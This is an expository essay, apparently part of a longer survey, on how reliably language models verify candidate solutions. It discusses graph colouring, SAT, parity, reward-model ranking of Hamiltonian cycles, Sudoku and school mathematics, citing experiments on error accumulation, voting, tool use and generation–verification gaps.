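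The error rates for solving do not carry over to checking. A solver may return to the same edges many times while it tries out colours, so it has more chances to make a mistake than a verifier, which needs to check each edge only once. But a solver can avoid trouble by giving vertices 6 and 7 different colours, while a verifier has to judge whatever colouring it receives.

### When voting helps

A common remedy for unreliable verdicts is to run the check several times and take the majority. This works if the errors are independent and each verdict is more likely right than wrong. If a verifier has a 30% chance of rejecting any correct colouring on each run, the majority of 15 independent runs will reject it about 5% of the time.

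A verifier can have the same 30% error rate because it always rejects the same 30% of correct colourings, for instance those that give vertices 6 and 7 the same colour. Voting then changes nothing. Voting can even raise the error rate if the verifier rejects each of these colourings on 80% of runs and never rejects any other correct colouring. A single run then wrongly rejects 24% of all correct colourings, but a majority vote over 15 runs wrongly rejects almost 30%.

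Accumulated errors cause a similar problem even when they are completely random. With 24 edges and a false-alarm rate of 5% per edge, a verifier accepts only 29% of correct colourings. Running the whole verifier five times and taking the majority verdict lowers this to 15%, because most of its verdicts on correct colourings are wrong. If the verifier instead checks each edge five times and takes the majority answer for that edge before combining the results, the false-alarm rate per edge falls to 0.12% and it accepts 97% of correct colourings. Both methods use the same number of comparisons.

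Repeated runs are not always independent attempts. The follow-up on invented edges used a temperature of 0 for most models, which makes them pick the most probable token each time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 Mini sometimes gave word-for-word identical replies to the same prompt. All five of Grok's errors at its highest setting came from two distinct replies, one given twice and the other three times.

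If the problem is with the last-numbered vertices, renumbering the graph before each run should help, because the invented edge would then fall on a different pair each time. Voting across runs could then remove any error that occurred in a minority of them. The colouring experiments did not include this.

### Judging SAT assignments

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave 12 open-weight models random 3-SAT formulas with proposed assignments and asked whether each assignment was valid. They switched off the models' built-in reasoning mode. The models came from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families and ranged from about 3 billion to 70 billion parameters.

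In one version, the model had to answer with only yes or no. In the other, it had to check the assignment against every clause and could show its working in a reply of up to 4,096 tokens. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Wrong assignments rejected, one-word answer | Balanced accuracy, one-word answer | Wrong assignments rejected, written check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 50% | 73% |
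| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5% | 51% | 99% |
| Qwen3 32B | 40% | 54% | 100% |
| Ministral 3B | 99.7% | 50% | 98% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73% | 68% | 100% |

When answering in one word, Ministral 3B rejected nearly every wrong assignment and Llama 3.1 8B rejected none. Each model gave nearly the same answer whether or not the assignment was valid, so neither was checking it. Kawada and Kellis judged 10 of the 12 models to be at chance by balanced accuracy. Gemma 4 31B was the only clear exception, and its figures imply that it accepted about 65% of valid assignments and 28% of invalid ones.

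Written checking looks far better, with 11 of the 12 models rejecting at least 90% of the wrong assignments and two rejecting all of them. But every assignment in this version was wrong, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have scored 100%, and the results don't include a false-rejection rate. This gap is serious because the error-accumulation model predicts that long formulas will mainly cause false rejections.

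The models also answered questions about individual clauses, and this test included both satisfied and violated ones. Eleven models had a balanced accuracy between 67% and 100%, and Llama 3.1 8B had 53%. Most could therefore tell the two kinds apart better than by guessing, but the lower accuracies are too low to be useful for judging a whole formula. A verifier that misjudges a third of satisfied clauses will accept a correct assignment for a 24-clause formula less than once in 10,000 attempts.

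Kawada and Kellis also studied whether models use the checks they can make. They asked each model to solve a formula and included a wrong assignment in the conversation, presented as either a tool result or a user's remark. The models returned that assignment in 93% to 100% of trials. Qwen3 32B rejected every wrong assignment when asked to judge it in writing, then returned every one as its own answer.

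The two tasks differed because, when solving, the model had to write only an assignment, which left no room for the clause-by-clause check that had worked before. The result shows that these models do not carry out such a check silently, but leaves open whether they would ignore a written one. In two scientific tasks where the models could write before answering, most wrote almost nothing. Gemma 4 31B was the exception, and it repeated the wrong answer less often the more it wrote. Its rate of doing so fell from 45% in the trials with the shortest working to 21% in those with the longest.

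### Finding assignments for longer formulas

The clearest measurements of how errors grow with the number of clauses come from tests of solving. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2-SAT, in which each clause has at most two alternatives. Programs can solve 2-SAT in polynomial time. The models had to say whether a formula was satisfiable and, if so, give an assignment, which a program then checked.

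In one family of formulas, a solution always exists and is easy to describe. The variables fall into two groups. Each clause in the first group requires at least one of two variables to be true, and each clause in the second requires at least one of two to be false. One more clause connects the groups by requiring that a variable p in the first is false or a variable q in the second is true. Setting every variable in the first group except p to true, and all the others to false, satisfies every clause.

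The table gives the percentage of 60 prompts (ten formulas, each in six wordings) on which two of the models correctly answered "satisfiable", and the percentage on which they also gave a valid assignment.

| Clauses | GPT-OSS-120B: "satisfiable" | GPT-OSS-120B: valid assignment | Llama 3.3 70B: "satisfiable" | Llama 3.3 70B: valid assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| 50 | 100 | 83 | 98 | 13 |
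| 100 | 100 | 53 | 100 | 2 |
| 200 | 73 | 23 | 98 | 0 |

Llama's seemingly excellent verdicts carry almost no information, because it also answered "satisfiable" for 88% of the formulas that had no solution. Stating the right answer and producing a certificate for it are separate abilities, and a test that scores only the answer can reward a model for habitually saying yes.

GPT-OSS-120B's success rate declined roughly as the error-accumulation model predicts, but more steeply. If each clause carried a fixed chance of a fatal error, a success rate of 83% at 50 clauses would imply 48% at 200. The actual rate was 23%, which means the implied error rate per clause rose from about 0.4% to 0.7%. Longer formulas thus seem to make each step less reliable, besides adding more steps. The numbers are rough because there were only ten formulas of each length, and the failures include replies that ran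 out of space as well as those with a wrong assignment.

Two further experiments suggest that the number of clauses matters apart from the difficulty of the logic. In one, adding easily satisfied clauses about unrelated variables lowered performance in all three satisfiable families. In the other, the researchers took a set of 50 clauses and added a copy with the variables renamed. These 100 clauses were about as hard as 100 different ones, although the same solution works for both halves.

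Reading the constraints also introduces errors. When a language model rewrote each clause as a short paragraph in a spy, heist or detective story, the solver's accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points. The logic had not changed, but the solver first had to work out which clause each paragraph expressed. A learned verifier would have to do the same before it could check an answer.

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 329 harder problems of 39 types, including graph colouring, Latin squares and scheduling. For each problem, a model had to produce a solution or correctly answer that there was none. The researchers kept only problems that at least one leading model had failed, so the scores are deliberately low. All the models tested were available by spring 2026, and the leading developers have since released stronger ones.

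On 79.0% of the problems, GPT-5.5 without tools correctly decided whether a solution existed, but its full answer was correct on only 66.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended reasoning, scored 72.0% and 18.5% on the same two measures. Always answering "yes" would have scored 69.3% on the first measure, close to Sonnet's 72.0%, because that share of the problems had a solution.

An invalid solution is only weak evidence of poor checking. A reliable verifier would have caught the error before the model submitted the solution, but the scoring gave no more credit for admitting failure than for a bad guess, so a model could submit a solution it had already found to be wrong.

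### Writing out every constraint

A verifier can reduce its errors by going through the constraints in writing, preferably starting from the list of edges. It copies each edge from the prompt, then looks up and compares the colours of its two vertices. As long as it copies accurately, it never has to check whether an edge is missing from the list. A verifier that starts from the colours instead picks two vertices of the same colour and checks whether an edge joins them. Usually none does, and the verifier has to confirm that the pair appears nowhere in the list, which is where GPT-4 tended to go wrong.

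This procedure lowers the false-alarm rate but leaves the exponent in (1 − a)ᵐ unchanged. The verifier can also skip or repeat a line.

Each constraint makes the written check longer. A line such as "7–12: red and blue, fine" takes perhaps 20 tokens, so 24 edges require about 500. A clause with three alternatives and their values might take 40, which makes 8,500 tokens for 213 clauses, more than twice the limit that Kawada and Kellis set. A graph with 10,000 edges would need about 200,000 tokens, each from a separate forward pass, while an ordinary program would check it in a fraction of a second. Each new token also attends to all the earlier ones, so the total attention computation grows roughly with the square of the length.

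A verifier can reject at the first conflict but must reach the end of the list before it accepts, so cutting its text short tends to prevent it from accepting. If the software counts unfinished checks as rejections, false rejections will increase with the length of the list, even if every line of the check is correct.

One alternative is to give each constraint its own short prompt. This keeps earlier lines from interfering with later ones and allows voting on each constraint, as described above. But a program has to split up the problem and combine the answers, and a program that has the list of edges and the colours could just as well compare the colours itself.

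### Running the check as code

Errors don't add up in the same way when a model writes a program to check the clauses and runs it. A correct loop will check all 213 clauses correctly, and would do the same for another thousand. A mistake in the loop can affect every candidate, but a few test cases with known answers will often expose it.

The model still has to get the problem into the program. If the graph is in a file, the program can read it directly. If the graph appears only in the prompt, the model has to copy every edge into the code, and it can make an error on each one. It also has to translate the rules correctly. A program that checks the edges but not whether every vertex has a colour will consistently accept some invalid candidates.

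Pati and colleagues measured how code affects solving by giving the models a Python environment that included SAT solvers. The models could use the environment for up to eight rounds per problem. The table shows the percentage of the 329 problems that each model answered entirely correctly.

| Model | Without tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 |
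| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 72.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 36.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 52 percentage points and nearly caught up with models that had been far ahead of it. These gains do not measure only checking, because the same environment let the models search for solutions. Both Claude models mostly wrote loops that tried many possibilities, while Grok 4.20 often passed the problem to a general-purpose solver.

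The benefit depended on how well a model could use the tools. Scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed on these problems, and DeepSeek's score on an easier set fell from 82.7% to 71.8%. Successful runs usually took several rounds of writing and correcting code. When the researchers replayed the runs with a limit of four rounds instead of eight, some models' scores fell by up to 37 percentage points.

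Even with Python, GPT-5.5 gave 63 wrong answers. In 21 of these, the model never formally submitted an answer, so the scoring software took one from its last message. Most of its other errors must have come from earlier choices, such as how to encode the problem, what to run and whether to test the result before submitting. A short checking program removes the accumulated small errors only if the model writes it correctly and acts on its output.

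## What training on checking teaches a model

GPT-4's ability to check answers probably came mostly from training on general text. A developer can also train a network on a particular check by giving it many candidates labeled with the correct verdicts. A third meaning of "easy to check" is therefore that training on such examples produces an accurate verifier. This is a stronger condition than the existence of suitable weights, because training also has to find them.

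### Parity: expressible but hard to learn

The usual example of the difference is parity, meaning whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Some checks, such as verifying a long plan for the puzzle Lights Out, depend on parity.

Transformers can express parity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a single network for all input lengths needs at least two layers to compute parity. The known two-layer designs have impractical features, such as position markers that depend on the input's length, but four layers are enough without these features. However, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that in practice transformers consistently struggle to learn parity on long inputs.

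*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this by sensitivity, which is the number of bits in a given input that would each change the function's output if flipped alone. For parity, the sensitivity is n on every n-bit input. For majority, the average over all inputs grows only like √n, and for a function that returns the first bit, the sensitivity is always 1.

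High sensitivity is a problem because attention takes averages. If a layer averages evenly over n bits, flipping one bit moves the average by only 1/n. To turn such a small change into the opposite answer, the network has to amplify it with large weights or layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size. This also amplifies any small error in the network's weights.

Hahn and Rofin measured this fragility by moving the weights θ a small distance ρ in a random direction Δ and averaging the squared change in the network's output T over inputs x and directions Δ:

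average of (T_θ₊Δ(x) − T_θ(x))².

This quantity is the sharpness of the solution. They proved that when a wide transformer computes parity with outputs of 1 and −1, its sharpness rises to about 1 on long inputs, however small ρ is. A network that always outputs 0 has the same error. The theorem gives no such lower bound for functions whose average sensitivity grows more slowly than n.

In experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity and hardly at all for majority or the first bit. At 25 bits, the training error of the successful runs fell suddenly just as sharpness jumped, as one would expect if training had to hit a very narrow target. However, the theorem applies only to inputs that grow without bound and to transformers in which every position attends to the whole input, unlike GPT-style models. It describes the loss landscape around a solution,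 not the path that training takes.

Written reasoning removes the difficulty. If the network writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found low sharpness with this method even at about 300 bits. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derived an upper limit on the error on unseen inputs. This limit grows linearly with length when the network writes such steps and exponentially when it does not. An upper limit cannot prove that training without the steps fails. Theirs also assumes that training finds a solution at least as flat as one they built by hand.

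The evidence is stronger for a harder version, in which only some bits count and the network has to learn which. The parities of any two different sets of bits agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess that includes all the right bits except one is therefore no better than chance, so training gives no signal that the guess is close. According to *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), when the number of relevant bits grows in proportion to n, no step-by-step learning method with a polynomial number of examples and queries does better than guessing, unless it also receives intermediate results.

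The same paper proves that a transformer can learn to solve the task directly if training starts with written steps and removes them in stages. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer. (This does not contradict the two-layer minimum, which applies to standard attention and to one network for all lengths.) Training can therefore reach weights that give a direct answer, but not from examples of inputs and answers alone.

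### Colourings and the verifier that always rejects

Unlike parity, the colouring check has low average sensitivity. In the five-vertex graph, there are ten ways to change the colour of one vertex. If the colouring is correct, an average of 8.7 of these changes make it wrong. But averaged over all 243 colourings, only 1.3 of the ten change the verdict, because most colourings are wrong and stay wrong. The theorem about sharp solutions therefore gives no reason to expect trouble with colourings.

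But the low average also means that the check is easy to imitate badly. In a random colouring with three colours, the two ends of an edge differ with probability 2/3. If one treats the edges as independent, a random colouring of a graph with 24 edges is correct with probability of roughly

(2/3)²⁴ ≈ 0.00006,

or about 6 in 100,000. A verifier that always rejects is right on about 99.994% of random colourings without looking at the graph. A training set of 10,000 random colourings would more often than not contain no correct one at all, and collecting 1,000 correct ones would take about 17 million random colourings.

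Transformers may be especially prone to this mistake. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on part of the input–output table of random functions of ten bits, then used them to fill in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals. A constant function, such as "always reject", is the least sensitive. Hahn and Rofin did not study colourings, but their result suggests that a transformer trained on very few correct examples will tend towards rejecting everything.

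An obvious remedy is to train on equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, where they trained models to judge their own answers to mathematics problems. Most of the answers were wrong early in training and most were right later, so the researchers selected equal numbers of each for every batch. They also dropped problems on which every attempt had failed.

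Balancing correct and wrong candidates stops a network from scoring well by always rejecting, but it does not force the network to check every edge. Suppose half the candidates are correct and the other half are random colourings of the 24-edge graph. A verifier that checks only 12 edges accepts every correct colouring and rejects 99.2% of the random ones. Checking the other 12 edges would barely improve its score, so training on random colourings does little to teach it to check them. If the wrong candidates have only one bad edge each, the same verifier rejects only half of them.

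A model may also find shortcuts that ignore the edges. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) studied BERT, an early transformer from Google, on logic problems. BERT was highly accurate on problems generated in the same way as its training data but failed on other problems of the same task. It relied on statistical features that happened to correlate with the right answer, and these were too numerous and complicated to remove easily from the data.

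Near-misses make these shortcuts less useful. One way to make a near-miss is to take a correct colouring and change one vertex to the colour of a neighbour, as Stechly and colleagues did for some of their test candidates. Another is to keep the colouring and replace one edge of the graph with an edge between two vertices of the same colour. The same colouring then appears once labelled "correct" and once labelled "wrong", so a network cannot succeed by looking at the colours alone. Even these near-misses are easier to judge than candidates chosen to mislead a particular verifier.

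### Ranking Hamiltonian cycles

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the edges of a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete, but checking a proposed route through ten vertices takes only ten look-ups. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, to tell Hamiltonian cycles from other orders of the vertices.

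For each graph, they put ten vertices in a random order and joined them in a ring, which guaranteed that a cycle existed. They then added each of the 35 other possible edges with 20% probability. Every example contained the list of edges, an order of the vertices that formed a cycle, and another that did not. There were 1,000 examples for training and 200 for testing.

The network had to give each order a score, or reward r. Training reduced the loss

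−ln σ(r(correct) − r(wrong)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

which is small when the correct order scores much higher. Razin and colleagues compared two ways of computing the score. An explicit reward model adds a small output layer that turns the network's final vector into a number. An implicit reward model uses the probability that the network gives to the text of the response. If x is the graph, y the order, π the trained model and π₀ the model before training, the score is

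r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where β is a fixed positive number, here 0.01.

Both versions ranked all the training pairs correctly. On new graphs, the explicit model ranked 98.0% of the pairs correctly and the implicit one 99.3%, averaged over three training runs. An implicit reward model is still a language model, so the researchers also asked it to write a cycle for every training and test graph, but it never wrote a correct one. Graphs with 8 or 12 vertices and other edge densities gave similar results.

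Razin and colleagues sampled only one answer per graph, which is too few to distinguish a success rate of zero from a rate of one in ten thousand. But the results still contrast clearly with the ranking score. A single cycle can be written in 20 of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten vertices, because it can start at any vertex and run in either direction, so random guessing would almost never succeed either.

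The ranking scores are weaker evidence of how well the model checks cycles. The paper's appendix describes the data as randomly generated and the wrong orders only as not forming a cycle, with no mention of near-misses. If the wrong orders were random, they were easy to reject. The graphs had an average of 17 of the 45 possible edges, so a random order would follow an edge on only about four of its ten steps, while a correct cycle follows one on all ten.

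The table gives the expected results for two imaginary verifiers, one that checks only four of the ten steps and one that checks all ten but misjudges each with 15% probability. Both give the higher score to the order with more steps that seem fine, and ties count as half.

| Verifier | Random wrong orders: pairs ranked correctly | Wrong orders with one missing edge: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
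| Looks at four of the ten steps | 99% | 70% |
| Judges each step with 85% accuracy | 98% | 67% |

These calculations assume that errors and missing edges are independent. They show that a model could score 98% or 99% while checking individual edges poorly, but they do not show that Pythia-1B worked in either way.

Ranking is also easier than giving a verdict. If the verifier that judges each step with 85% accuracy accepted an order only when it approved all ten steps, it would accept just 20% of correct orders. To rank two orders correctly, it only has to approve more steps in the correct one than in the other.

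A ranking test does not require scores to be comparable across graphs either. A wrong order for one graph may score higher than a correct order for another without affecting the result. Using the scores to decide whether an order is correct would require a cut-off that works for all graphs, including those with no Hamiltonian cycle, which the experiment left out.

### Why learning to rank does not require learning to generate

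The failure to write cycles might seem odd for the implicit reward model, because it raises a response's score by making the response more probable. Razin and colleagues proved that this need not make the model a useful generator. They call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if, for every prompt, each correct response scores at least δ more than each wrong one. Their theorem states that an implicit reward model can meet this condition although its probability of producing a correct response is at most

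e^(δ/β)

times what it was before training.

The proof multiplies the original probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), leaves the wrong responses unchanged, and divides all the probabilities by the same number so that they again add up to 1. This division shifts all the scores for a prompt equally, so the difference in score between a correct and a wrong response is β ln(e^(δ/β)) = δ, as required.

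For example, if the original model writes a correct cycle once in a million attempts, doubling the probability of every correct cycle is enough to rank all of them above all wrong orders. With β = 0.01, the margin is 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007. The model now ranks perfectly but writes a correct cycle only about twice in a million attempts. The theorem is much weaker for a large margin. A margin of 1 with the same β allows the probability to grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit for graphs of this size.

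Like the results on what transformers can express, this theorem proves only that suitable probabilities exist, not that training will find them. The experiment shows that training did find them for ten-vertex graphs, within the limits of the ranking test.

Razin and colleagues also found that what a model learns from such training can depend on how its score is read out. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. On new problems from the same set, both types ranked about 97% of the pairs correctly. On math solutions from another set, RewardBench, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

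They attribute the difference to wording. Training an implicit model raises the probability of particular tokens, but may not raise the probability of a response that says the same thing in other tokens. An explicit model scores a vector representing the whole response, and responses with similar meanings often have similar vectors. But after training on general conversations, explicit models ranked only 51.3% of the RewardBench mathematics pairs correctly, compared with 73.7% for the implicit models.

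### Whether a verifier needs fewer examples

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argued that a verifier can be easier to learn than a generator because it is a simpler function. The argument was meant to explain a difference between two ways of training language models on human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one. The other method first trains a reward model on the pairs, then has the generator write new responses and trains it on the reward model's rankings of them. The second method often works better, although the reward model adds no information about people's preferences beyond what is in the pairs.

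A standard result in learning theory suggests why a simpler function might need fewer examples. Suppose that the right function belongs to a finite set H, and a learner picks any function in H that fits all its examples. With probability at least 1 − p, its error rate on new examples will be at most ε if the number of examples is at least

(ln |H| + ln(1/p)) / ε.

If the verifier is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions and the generator is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the term ln |H| is 100 times larger for the generator. Swamy and colleagues reason that, for problems in NP but not in P, a small circuit can verify solutions but no small circuit can generate them, so the verifier should need fewer examples.

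They raised two objections to this argument themselves. Bounds of this type often fail to predict how deep neural networks behave. Developers also commonly use the same network design for the reward model and the generator, so training could produce an equally large set of functions for both, and the formula then gives the same number of examples for each.

They answer that training tends to find simpler functions among those that fit the data, so a simple verifier may still take fewer examples to learn, even in a very large network. The reward model then narrows the search to generators that score well under some simple verifier.

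Parity over an unknown set of bits is a simple function, but a network trained on inputs and answers alone fails to learn it. There are only 2ⁿ such parities on n bits, so the formula requires few examples, and ordinary algebra can find the right one from slightly more than n of them. The verifier therefore has to be easy for the training method to learn, which a short program or a small circuit does not guarantee.

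Swamy and colleagues tested their explanation on short summaries of online posts. The two-stage method beat DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points in how often GPT-4o preferred its summaries, even though both used the same preference data and starting model. A reward model much smaller than the generator also chose among summaries about as well as one the generator's size, which fits the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

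They then tried to remove the difference in difficulty between generating and judging. In one test, the model wrote summaries of only two words, which makes generation almost as simple as judging. The two-stage method gained at most about one percentage point. In the second test, they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A verifier for this score has to have learned the reference summaries, and a generator that has learned them can copy them. The two-stage method gave no improvement in this test.

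Both results fit the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. Two-word summaries leave less room for one method to do better than another. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that has not learned the references gives poor feedback, which would remove the gain regardless of the generator's difficulty. The experiments measured the quality of the final summaries, not how many examples it takes to learn each task. Preferences between summaries have no program verifier, so the results apply only loosely to colourings.

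Swamy and colleagues found that implicit reward models, which are built from a generator's token probabilities, were less accurate than models with a separate score. They argued that implicit models have to learn the generator's harder task. Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles conflicts with this explanation. Generating a Hamiltonian cycle is much harder than checking one, so the implicit model should have done worse, but it did slightly better. Implicit models' greater dependence on wording explains the difference in accuracy more directly, but it leaves open whether verifiers need fewer examples than generators.

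### Whether practice at solving teaches checking

Learning to solve problems does not necessarily make a model better at checking solutions. Chen and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, rewarding one copy of each for correct solutions and another only for correct verdicts on its own solutions. The table shows each trained copy's accuracy, in percent, at judging solutions written by another model.

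| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training on solutions did not improve the smallest model's verdicts and made the middle-sized model's verdicts worse. But it improved the largest model's verdicts nearly as much as training on verdicts did, so Chen and colleagues' general conclusion that training a model to generate solutions does not improve its checking is too strong. These results are plain accuracies, which also depend on the share of solutions that were correct.

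Training on verdicts also improved the models' own solutions, about as much as training on solutions did. This is compatible with the Pythia-1B result, because Razin and colleagues proved only that a model can learn to verify without learning to generate, not that it must. The tasks also differ. Chen and colleagues' models could already solve some of the problems, and judging a mathematics answer can involve solving the problem, whereas checking a Hamiltonian cycle gives no practice in finding one.

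### A check that compares two numbers

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined how a trained network checks its own work. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on CountDown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. (The Game of 24 is the same game with a fixed target.) Training rewarded correct final answers and the required format, but not the model's verdicts on its attempts along the way.

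The trained model writes one attempt after another and marks whether each works. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, it marks several failed attempts "not 28" and then writes that 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 works. Because the format is regular, the researchers could examine the network just before each verdict.

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which gather information from earlier positions in parallel. Lee and colleagues looked for heads that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target in the prompt when the model had just reached that target. They found 33 such heads out of 576. They then switched these off in 300 cases where the model had found a correct answer and accepted it. In nearly all of them, the model marked the correct attempt as wrong and went on searching. Switching off three of the heads, all in the same layer, had almost the same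 effect.

The heads evidently help the network compare the result it has just written with the target in the prompt. Lee and colleagues call this context-based verification, because the text already contains the value that the result has to match. This check is much narrower than a program verifier's for the game, because it does not establish that the arithmetic leading to the result was right or that the attempt used the given numbers properly. GPT-4's answer 6 / (1 / 4) in the Game of 24, which left out a number, would pass this check.

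To check a graph colouring, a model must compare the colours at the two ends of every edge, rather than match a single value given in the prompt. The test for one edge resembles the comparison in CountDown, except that it succeeds when the two colours differ, not when they match.

The experiment also tested only whether the model still accepted correct attempts, so the 300 cases don't show how often it would accept wrong ones. Without the three heads, the model defaulted to "not", the usual verdict in a search where most attempts fail.

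Training on CountDown probably strengthened a mechanism that was already there. Given five worked examples, the original Qwen model could play the game in the same format, and switching off the heads that attend to the target disrupted its verdicts, as it had in the trained model. Switching off only the three heads had less effect than in the trained model. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, switching off 351 heads usually made it reject a correct attempt at first, but it then corrected itself and accepted the answer, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the check.

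## Whether models judge answers better than they produce them

"Easy to check" can also mean that a model judges answers better than it produces them, even if many of its verdicts are wrong. A model needs this relative advantage to improve its own answers, since a mediocre verifier can still help a poor solver.

Since a coin toss already gets half of all verdicts right, a fairer measure is how much the verdicts improve the answers.

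### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation–verification gap as the accuracy gained when a verifier filters a model's answers. Let f be the model that answers and g the model that judges. J(f) is the average accuracy of f's answers, and f[g] stands for the answers that remain after g has discarded the ones it rejects. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

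When a model checks its own work, f and g are the same model. (The full definition also lets g weight the answers by a score instead of discarding some of them.)

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 20 times. It then checks its own answers and accepts 16 of the 20 correct ones and 16 of the 80 wrong ones. Half of the accepted answers are correct, so keeping only those raises accuracy from 20% to 50%.

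The relative gap divides this gain by the largest gain possible, then averages over all questions:

relative gap = average of (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

In the example, perfect filtering would have gained 80 points, so the relative gap is 30/80, or 37.5%.

Both numbers depend on the generator as well as the verifier. The table uses the same verifier as the example, which accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and varies only how often the generator is right.

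| Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.9 | 3% |
| 20% | 50% | 30 | 38% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 7.3 | 73% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 | 75% |

The gap is small when nearly every answer is right, because filtering has few wrong answers to remove, and also when nearly every answer is wrong, because there are few right answers to keep. The relative gap corrects only for the first case.

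For a single question, let p be the chance that an answer is correct, s the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and e the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

gap = p(1 − p)(s − e) / (ps + (1 − p)e).

Unless p is 0 or 1, the gap is positive whenever s is larger than e. A positive gap therefore shows that the verdicts carry some information, but not that the model judges answers better than it produces them. For example, a model that answers correctly 90% of the time might accept 60% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 60% of the time, but keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy to 93%.

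A positive gap also does not show that checking takes less work than answering, because a model could judge an answer by solving the problem again and seeing whether the results match. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time and gives each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. It then accepts 60% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 60% to 90%, even though each check takes as much work as answering.

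### Sudoku and school mathematics

Song and colleagues mostly tested base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each model answered every question 128 times and judged each answer once. One task was 4×4 Sudoku, with 288 puzzles that each have a single solution. Checking a grid means confirming that all 12 groups (four rows, four columns and four 2×2 blocks) contain each digit from 1 to 4 once, and that the digits given at the start are unchanged. Another task was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems.

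The table shows results from both tasks, with a written justification before each verdict. Accuracies are percentages and gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | School maths accuracy | School maths gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 0.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.1 | −0.1 | 76.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.8 | 17.0 | 81.7 | 2.5 |
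| Llama-3 70B | 1.6 | −0.8 | 74.2 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.7 | 5.5 | 71.7 | 3.3 |

On Sudoku, the Qwen-2 models up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from their own verdicts, while the 72-billion-parameter model nearly tripled its accuracy. Size alone was not enough, since Llama-3 70B had a negative gap. On school mathematics, all but the smallest models gained at least a little.

Low accuracy on Sudoku does not fully explain the missing gaps. With a verifier that accepted 80% of correct grids and 20% of wrong ones, Qwen-2 7B would have gained almost 6 points, and even the two smaller models would have gained about 2. The models' own verdicts must have barely distinguished correct grids from wrong ones.

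Even the successful verifiers were weak. After filtering, only 26% of Qwen-2 72B's grids were correct. If all the puzzles were equally hard, the model accepted correct grids about 3.6 times as often as wrong ones. The same calculation gives 4.5 for Llama-3.1 70B, so it may have been the better verifier. Its gap was only a third as large because it wrote fewer correct grids for the verifier to find.

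This pattern is the reverse of what we would expect from the argument from NP. Song and colleagues note that Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-hard to solve but easy to check. School arithmetic takes a few steps to solve and about as many to check, so complexity theory gives little reason to expect a gap there.

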